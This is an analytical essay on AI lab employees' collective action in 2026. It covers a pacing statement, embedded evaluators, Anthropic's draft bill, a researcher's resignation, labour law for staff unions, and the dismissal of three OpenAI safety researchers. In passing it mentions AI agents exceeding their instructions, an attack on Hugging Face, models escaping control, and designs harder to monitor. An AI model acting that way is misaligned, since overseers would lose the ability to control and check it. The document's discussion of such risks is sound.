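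Other signatories thought the danger had already arrived. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Anyone who agrees with them would find a request for future tools inadequate, because labs can continue the dangerous work while governments develop the tools. The statement also sets no condition under which anyone must use the tools once they exist.

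### Congress, Amodei's essay and the White House accord

Representative Ted Lieu linked the statement to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch", according to The Next Web. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes two other proposals on catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Stopping one dangerous model is useful, but it is different from controlling the pace of frontier development as a whole. The Act also dates from July, so its sponsors had probably started work before the statement appeared. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted the other bill. Congress had passed no new law by late November.

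On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. On 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and provides for outside auditors. President Trump brought in xAI, which the staff statement had not done, but he still opposed a slowdown and dismissed calls for one as "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

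These events followed the statement, but it is hard to show that the statement caused any of them. Anthropic had already called for a way to pause in June, so Amodei might have written his essay anyway. The attack on Hugging Face could have led separately to the signatures, the companies' promises and the accord. Reports of more agents exceeding their instructions also appeared from late August. The statement may have had a modest effect by making it easier for executives to support pacing, since their own chief scientists had already done so.

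### Whether the labs admitted outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a lab and see material that outsiders normally do not. They could raise p in the earlier formula, the chance that a broken norm becomes known, without any employee leaking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual practice of testing a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

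On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Apollo at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
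|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| **Talking to staff** | As a colleague would, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Only authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest people |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |

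By these terms, Anthropic has largely kept its promise, though METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that needs the company's approval to publish its findings. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

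The exception for model architecture could matter a lot. Redwood Research had suggested that an outside body interview employees to check how much computation a model does without writing anything readable. METR probably could not do this under these terms, because Anthropic's staff are not allowed to tell it about a model's design.

The scheme's small size is another limitation. Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and he expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produces.

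OpenAI's version is narrower. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, though readers would not learn what the information was.

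The other three evaluators at OpenAI have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In late November, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. This suggests the company was judging itself by the weaker of its two promises. Apollo called its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, so OpenAI may widen the access later.

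OpenAI also had reasons to act that were unrelated to its staff. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, the day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* sets out the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in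 Washington to block a model, and no other federal agency could do so by itself. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin also pointed out that the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and that each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

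Anthropic replied that the bill would require labs to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also had reason to fear broad federal powers. The Pentagon had blacklisted it, and in June the Trump administration had used export controls to make it suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Wiblin accepted this concern but said state attorneys general could also be allowed to petition the court, so that the outcome would not depend on one hostile or passive official.

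The bill fits badly with the statement Amodei had signed. The signatories worried that AI might improve faster than people could understand it, and they wanted a way to gain time before that happened. A judge who must wait until a catastrophe is imminent may act too late for that. The statement made no promise about legislation, so Amodei did not break one, but his bill shows how little signing it committed anyone to.

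The critics had more effect on Anthropic than the statement did. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic, which had a reputation for promoting safety, as now on the defensive. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The critics, many of them safety advocates outside the company, could respond only because someone had leaked the draft. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to object too. The changes he had heard of would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but would still not let them halt a model's training or deployment.

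## Resigning in protest or organising inside the firm

Most people risked little by signing the Pacing the Frontier statement, because their employers had endorsed it. Six weeks later, one signatory, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon, resigned. He announced it on X on 8 September 2026, and much of the press covered it the next day. Many colleagues who shared his fears stayed, and some of them began to organise.

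### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He claimed that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. In the longer thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he added that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit their fears in private.

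He criticised the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that many OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but raced anyway because they expected no rival to act as responsibly as they would.

Coxon, whom Axios called a whistleblower, did not reveal a broken rule. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. He was fairly hopeful about coordination between American labs, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more feasible. He thought preventing a global race might take something more drastic, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they would stay quiet or use the moment to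 demand different conditions.

Anthropic's shares vest only after six months in the job, so Coxon gave his up by leaving after four. Their value is not public. He kept his equity in OpenAI. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably left with vested stock.

Several people publicly agreed with Coxon while still employed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Inside Anthropic, one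 employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. These people already shared Coxon's opinion, but his resignation showed them how many others did and made it easier to say so.

Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who agree on little else, called for investigations and regulation, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency for AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. Congress held hearings but passed no AI law that autumn.

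Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation. Altman had told OpenAI staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Coxon may have hastened both, but his influence, like that of the July statement, is hard to separate from other causes.

### Why people believe someone who gives something up

A lab researcher who warns about AI may believe the warning, or may enjoy the attention or want to make the technology sound powerful. Suppose a listener thinks belief and non-belief equally likely. If 60 per cent of believers and 30 per cent of non-believers would sign a statement that puts nothing at risk, a signature raises the probability of belief to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67 per cent. If 5 per cent of believers and only 0.5 per cent of non-believers would give up a job and unvested shares, a resignation raises the probability to 0.05 / (0.05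 + 0.005), or 91 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning only requires that the sacrifice deter non-believers proportionally more than believers.

Coxon made this argument himself when he told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". It is a good answer to people who dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, but a weaker one to the suspicion that he wanted attention, since his post had about 140 million views by the time Alberto discussed it in *The Singularity Paradox*. But he could not have counted on that, because he had never posted before. A pretraining researcher can also find another well-paid job, so his sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks.

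Resigning at a personal sacrifice is evidence that someone holds a belief, but not that the belief is true. Coxon based his forecast on models and incidents that his colleagues had also seen, and some of them drew milder conclusions. Hubinger's reply is more informative in one respect, because he said something unflattering about his employer while working there, and he is still there to answer questions about it.

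### The argument over quitting

Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice. When a researcher resigns, managers no longer hear from someone who understands the systems and can object before a decision is final. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers, and 170 of them would act if it broke a safety norm. With the values used earlier for the chance of discovery (0.8) and the lab's loss if everyone acted (8), the expected sanction is 0.8 × 0.17 × 8 = 1.09, just enough to deter the lab. If 20 of the 170 resign and the lab replaces them with people who would not act, the sanction drops to 0.96 and the lab does better by racing.

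Resignations can also persuade others to act. In the same example, the sanction rises above 1 again if the 20 departures persuade just seven of the remaining staff. The reaction to Coxon suggests that one well-publicised resignation can have this effect, but most departures get far less attention. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google soon afterwards because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

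Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against making resignation the general rule. He coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the position that worried employees should quit, and worried companies and countries should stop, whether or not anyone else does. Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* before attacking it. According to the summary, Alexander thinks a coordinated global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks survival depends largely on labs whose staff take the danger seriously, and SURA would remove those people from the labs.

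An example shows why the two writers need to settle how likely humanity is to survive if the race continues. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and humanity's chance of survival is 90 per cent with a pause and 50 per cent without one. The overall chance of survival is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54 per cent. If a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 12 per cent but weakens safety work, cutting survival without a pause to 49 per cent, the overall chance falls slightly, to 53.9 per cent. But if survival without a pause were only 20 per cent, and the resignations cut it to 19 per cent, they would raise the overall chance from 27 to 27.5 per cent. Someone therefore has good reason to favour quitting if they think the race is nearly hopeless, and to stay if they think the labs might manage.

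Mowshowitz believes that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works", and Coxon's case supports him. He also argues on moral grounds, regardless of these estimates, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, is even less accepting of people who stay. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She tries to shame individuals who join the labs. But shame only deters people who care what safety advocates think, so a lab could end up hiring more of those who don't.

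The effect of resigning on safety depends largely on the researcher's job. Coxon was making models more capable and O'Callahan was speeding up chips, so their departures took little directly from safety research. An evaluator who quits may leave a dangerous model less well tested. SURA asks both capabilities researchers and evaluators to quit, which seems to be its weakest point. But a capabilities researcher who stays to influence colleagues speeds up the race every working day, and needs to be quite influential to make up for it.

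Resigning and organising inside the firm can overlap. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objecting and quitting work in much the same way, because companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and become harder to hire and keep. An employee can also threaten to leave unless the lab changes something. Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice, helps people consider this option before they resign.

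### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon's post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin said some staff might be wondering whether to leave too, but encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

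According to Astral Codex Ten, by November the Coalition was supporting employees who wanted to organise and looking into several forms an organisation could take. Neither that account nor the one in The Irish Times gives a membership figure or names other founders, so it is impossible to say whether the Coalition could persuade enough people to stop work that a training run would slow. Its secrecy is understandable while members fear for their jobs, but a lab's managers have little reason to worry about the group if they cannot guess its size.

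The Coalition appeared during a dispute over whether to keep training. After Coxon resigned, employees at several labs urged executives to pause until the technology had proper safeguards, six people told the New York Times. Executives often agreed about the danger but had reasons to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, Chinese companies had competitive models, and a joint pause might break antitrust law. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that by the end of November, the leaders of both companies were calling for stricter rules and citing their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models. Those pauses moved the executives closer to their worried staff, but the executives chose the terms and how long the pauses lasted.

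### Alexander's proposal for staff organisations

In November 2026 Alexander proposed in Astral Codex Ten that the safety-conscious employees who stay at each lab form an organisation, which could call itself a union or something gentler, such as a research council. He expected these groups to rely on the legal protection for "concerted activity" rather than seek official recognition. He described this protection as covering two or more workers acting together on almost anything that resembles labour activism.

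The groups would have several tasks:

- hold labs to promises, such as the one to admit outside evaluators, by setting deadlines;
- demand information about how much computing power goes to safety, and about how far AI is speeding up AI research;
- resist unfair dismissals;
- agree with groups at other labs that neither will build something dangerous.

Alexander also sees a benefit for well-meaning executives. Outsiders doubt a lab's promises because nobody inside can enforce them, so a staff group that would protest a broken promise makes the lab's promises more credible. This is a good argument for any lab that wants rivals to trust it, but it will appeal less to labs that prefer to keep their options open.

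Alexander's case rests mostly on the scarcity of top researchers. He argues that the best are worth tens of millions of dollars each, so a lab will want to negotiate if a dozen threaten to walk out, whatever the law requires. Lovely makes a similar point in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, and both writers warn that automation will erode this power. Alexander cites OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October as an example of what a union might prevent, and he thinks the accusations against them were false. OpenAI disputes this and says the three mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

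KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar workers as largely detached from organised labour, though AI and immigration enforcement were giving them new reasons to unionise. The nearest precedent at a frontier lab is the union campaign at DeepMind's London office, which falls under British law.

### What American labour law protects

Alexander is right that employees don't need a recognised union to have legal protection when they act together. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court applied this to seven machinists without a union who were fired for walking out of a freezing workshop, and their employer had to take them back.

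However, the protection has a limit, which the Court explained in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Workers may campaign outside their own workplace to improve their lot as employees, but they lose protection when the connection to their interests as employees becomes too weak. Campaigns for public safety can fail this test. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nurses reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, found them unprotected because they had acted for the residents and not over their own working conditions. A researcher who objects that a model could harm strangers is in a similar position.

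The table applies these decisions to demands that a staff group might make. No court has ruled on such a demand at an AI lab, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Demand | Connection with working conditions | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Severance or retraining if AI takes over research jobs | Direct | Likely |
| No punishment for raising concerns | Direct | Likely |
| More staff for an overworked safety team | Direct if the complaint is about workload | Fairly likely |
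| A deadline for admitting outside evaluators | Weak | Doubtful |
| No training of a model that is harder to monitor | Weak | Unlikely |

Alexander's suggestion that groups begin with AI that automates AI research has a legal advantage. Such AI threatens researchers' own jobs, so they can object to it as workers, and colleagues who don't worry about extinction might join them. But even a recognised union might not be able to make a lab bargain over whether to build such a system. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business, though it had to bargain over the effects on staff. A lab would probably argue that choosing what to build is likewise a decision about the direction of the company.

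Legal protection also depends on how people protest. The Act generally protects workers who stop work altogether, but not those who stay on the payroll and refuse only the tasks they dislike, which the Board treats as a partial strike. A researcher who refused to help with one dangerous design but kept working on other projects would thus be easier to dismiss than one who walked out. Public criticism is risky too. In a 1953 case, the Court let a television station dismiss technicians who had attacked the quality of its programmes in handbills that did not mention their labour dispute.

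Supervisors have no protection under the Act. It lists twelve kinds of authority over other employees, including hiring, disciplining, assigning and responsibly directing them, and anyone who holds one of these and uses independent judgement on the employer's behalf is a supervisor. *what if ai safety employees unionised*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the correct point that a team lead is not automatically a supervisor. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the Board decided that someone "responsibly directs" others only if the employer holds them accountable for the others' work. Many research leads would meet that test. The courts also exclude managerial employees, who shape the employer's policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that Yeshiva University's professors were managerial because they effectively ran its academic affairs, and a lab could argue the same about researchers who help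 decide which models to release.

The law therefore tends to protect junior staff more than the senior people a lab would least want to lose. Alexander replies that senior people do not need the protection, since a lab would be foolish to dismiss them. That is plausible for a dozen famous researchers acting together, but less reassuring for an ordinary engineer whose visa depends on the job. An employee who wins a case gets reinstatement and back pay, minus what they earned elsewhere in the meantime. The Board cannot fine the lab, so losing a case is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue.

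An employer may hire permanent replacements for people striking over pay or conditions, but the strikers it replaces remain entitled to return when suitable jobs open. Alexander also says that a company can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled, which makes the rule sound slightly harsher than it is.

### Two staff groups refusing the same design

Alexander's main example concerns the looped designs that worried researchers when they learned about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's managers tell researchers to build a model that is harder to monitor. The staff group objects, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI does not. The group then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic built such a model. If it says yes, Altman's argument fails, and both groups can refuse.

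In the earlier game, a lab that holds back alone gets 1 while its racing rival gets 4. If both staff groups can impose a sanction of 1.6, both labs hold back and get 3. The phone call between the groups doesn't make either sanction larger, but it gives OpenAI's managers reason to think that holding back will probably get them 3 instead of 1. It also gives OpenAI's staff reason to think that their sacrifice won't simply give Anthropic the lead. The agreement would have most of its effect through the staff, because more of them may then be willing to refuse.

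The groups at Anthropic and OpenAI would have to find out whether either lab was cheating. Anthropic lets its staff discuss many things with METR, its outside evaluator, but not model architecture, so it would hardly let them discuss it with OpenAI employees. The Anthropic group could still promise to strike if Anthropic cheated, and a strike would warn OpenAI's staff without revealing the design. That works only if enough people at Anthropic know what the company is building. A lab could defeat the agreement by giving the work to a small team who had not joined it.

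Antitrust law restricts this arrangement less than it would a contract between the labs. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour is not an article of commerce. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union is exempt when it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. Two staff groups that deal only with each other satisfy the second condition, but it is doubtful that they satisfy the first, since they would be acting mainly for the public.

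The exemption is much weaker once managers take part. In *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945), an electricians' union in New York had joined local manufacturers and contractors to shut out equipment made elsewhere, and the Court held that the union had lost its exemption. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to a union that agrees with one set of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman offered to drop the looped design provided that the staff got Anthropic to drop it too, and they agreed, a court might well treat that as the same kind of deal. Alexander hopes that unions can make agreements when "executives' hands are tied", but the more an executive welcomes the agreement, the less legally safe it is. An executive who funded or helped to run the group would also create a problem, because the labour act forbids employers to dominate or support a labour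 organisation.

Alexander concedes that his example may be borderline legal, depending partly on whether it looks like "a nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives. He is excited about it anyway, because human-level AI might arrive before any litigation ends and the penalties would probably be weak. He may be right about the timing, but it is doubtful that the penalties would be weak, since antitrust plaintiffs can win treble damages and subscribers have sued over an alleged slowdown.

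The agreement would also not bind anyone else, so Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could build the looped model while OpenAI and Anthropic held back. Alexander accepts this but thinks a deal between two staff groups might still give governments something to copy.

### Whether staff care more about safety than managers do

Organised staff might push some labs away from caution, although the argument so far assumes the opposite. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. The company's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the statement on pacing, but only about 3 per cent of its staff did. Alberto describes two groups inside every AI company: people who build the technology because they fear what would happen if they didn't, and people who can imagine nothing better to do. The second group has no obvious reason to strike for a slower release.

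There is also evidence that OpenAI's staff are more cautious than some of its leaders. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), a report on election donors, found that OpenAI workers had sided with their competitor. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal Slack messages to describe a political dispute in which staff prevailed over Greg Brockman. But donors, people who argue on Slack and the dozen employees who spoke to the New York Times are not a random sample. An anonymous survey of staff at each lab would be better evidence than any of these reports.

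The legal form of the organisation matters a great deal if only a minority of researchers puts safety first. A recognised American union represents everyone in its bargaining unit, including people who would rather protect the value of their shares. If only 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers supported delaying a release, a recognised union would probably vote the delay down. An informal group of the 200 could still refuse to work on the release. With the earlier values, the expected sanction on the lab would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.28, enough to deter it. Alexander chose informal groups because they are easier to set up, but a minority's ability to act without winning a vote may be the better reason.

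## Secrecy and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Two hundred researchers can refuse to work on an unsafe release only if they know which safeguards their lab has dropped. Researchers at rival labs need the same information to criticise the lab or turn down its job offers. The expected sanction is C = p × s × L, where p is the chance that a breach becomes known, s is the share of researchers who act, and L is the lab's loss if everyone acted. With the earlier values of s = 0.25 and L = 8, the expected sanction is 2p, which deters the lab only if p is above one half.

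A lab that publishes less gives outside experts less to check. If it also divides a project so that each team sees only its own part, fewer people can recognise a breach of safety norms. Those who do may keep quiet if they could be fired for talking to outsiders.

Suppose 32 people know that their lab skipped a safety test, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling someone outside. The chance p that at least one of them tells is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 0.8. If only ten people know, p drops to 0.4 and the expected sanction drops from 1.6 to 0.8, which is too little to deter the lab. Fear has a smaller effect in this example. If all 32 people know but fear halves each person's chance of speaking, p is about 0.56 and the expected sanction is still just large enough to deter the lab.

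These numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. A lab can also use the same arithmetic to defend its secrecy, because each extra person who knows about a new training method might pass it to a rival.

### Publication limits and internal compartments

In March 2023 OpenAI left the size, architecture and training method of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. That July the newspaper reported that OpenAI had tightened security after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models. Staff on a sensitive project could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues whom the company had admitted to the project.

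Anthropic excludes model architectures from the access it gave METR in October 2026 because it thinks they have a high risk of leaking, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in Hindustan Times.

The labs' fear of theft is reasonable. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. A six-month embargo only delays outside checking, though the lab may have released a new model by then. Secrecy about architecture does more damage to the norm that models' reasoning should be readable, because a model's design affects how much it can work out without writing anything down.

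### Three careers across labs, an evaluator and government

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had between them worked at two frontier labs, an outside evaluator and a government institute, according to the letter they published after their dismissal. Korbak wrote his doctorate on aligning language models and worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which now evaluates OpenAI's models. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The three also write that Wang coined the term "pacing" and that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement.

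They had started the 2025 paper on readable reasoning before they joined OpenAI. People with careers like these carry a norm from one employer to the next, which is how Haas expects an epistemic community to spread its ideas. But an employee with friends at an evaluator and a rival lab also has more chances to reveal a secret by accident.

It was not always clear who counted as an outsider. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research when he drafted a proposal that labs should avoid less readable designs, OpenAI's most sensitive subject. METR then contracted him to help with its authorised inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's worst incident, and later hired him.

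### From the Hugging Face inquiry to the dismissals

OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry by METR and put Korbak on the team working with METR. People inside the company disagreed about how much METR should see. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. He wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

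Balesni was meanwhile working on limits that several labs could accept. He posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

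On 1 September The Information published its article on the design of GPT-6 Astra, and within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times, security staff called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in some Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October.

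### The allegations and the answers

The three researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation, so they know of the allegations only from conversations and the company's public statements. For each allegation, the table shows what is disputed and what both sides appear to accept.

| Allegation | Apparently undisputed | Contested | Outsiders cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak's contact with METR** | Working with METR was part of his job, and he also used Signal | Whether he broke a clear policy | What the deleted messages contained |
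| **Balesni's cross-company work** | He discussed limits on model design with people outside OpenAI | Whether he disclosed company secrets | What he shared, and what his managers had approved |
| **Wang's access to an executive's email** | She had access to the inbox | Whether she did anything worse than make a mistake | How often she opened the executive's messages, and what OpenAI objects to |
| **The leak to The Information** | OpenAI investigated it and questioned all three | Whether they leaked anything; they deny it, and OpenAI has not publicly named them as the source | Who the source was |

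Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job", which addresses whether he should have talked to METR at all, but not what he told METR or how. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, though its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the letter describes rules that the company made up during the investigation. These descriptions could both be accurate if OpenAI had a clear rule about confidential information but had not decided how to apply it to an unprecedented inquiry.

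The use of disappearing messages doesn't prove either side right. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But they also erase the record that could have cleared him or proved OpenAI right.

Balesni says a manager told him during his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking. In his defence, he says he kept his managers informed and discussed the work with board members and executives. None of them has publicly confirmed this.

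Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never removed it after she asked almost a year ago. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so the company must object to something Wang did with it, but it has not said what. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them.

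Balesni had little to gain from the leak, because the article damaged his negotiations. He says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The three researchers have given a detailed account that OpenAI could contradict if it were false, while OpenAI has made only general statements. This counts somewhat in the researchers' favour, but companies often avoid discussing dismissals for legal reasons, and in a note that The Indian Express (2026) reprints, OpenAI claimed a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator. If that is true, the letter leaves out the most serious charge.

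Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. But Pachocki had publicly expressed the same worry, and OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations, so the opinion alone seems an unlikely reason. More plausibly, managers stopped trusting people who pursued the concern with outsiders. The researchers may have seen these conversations as ordinary safety work, while a security team hunting for a leak may have seen them as a breach. Balesni has considered a less sinister explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him wishes it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

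Whoever is right, the vague charges probably make colleagues more cautious than a clear rule would. Employees could comply with a ban on Signal by using Slack, but those who know only that three colleagues lost the company's trust may avoid outside safety groups altogether.

### The dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In April 2024 the company had dismissed two members of its Superalignment team, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

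In both years OpenAI accused safety staff of mishandling information, and the known disputes were partly about what an employee may show to outside researchers. But five dismissals are too few to show that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against its critics. Safety researchers consult outsiders more than most engineers do, so they would break such rules more often even if the company enforced them fairly. The useful comparison would be with staff who shared similar information for other reasons, and OpenAI has not published those figures.

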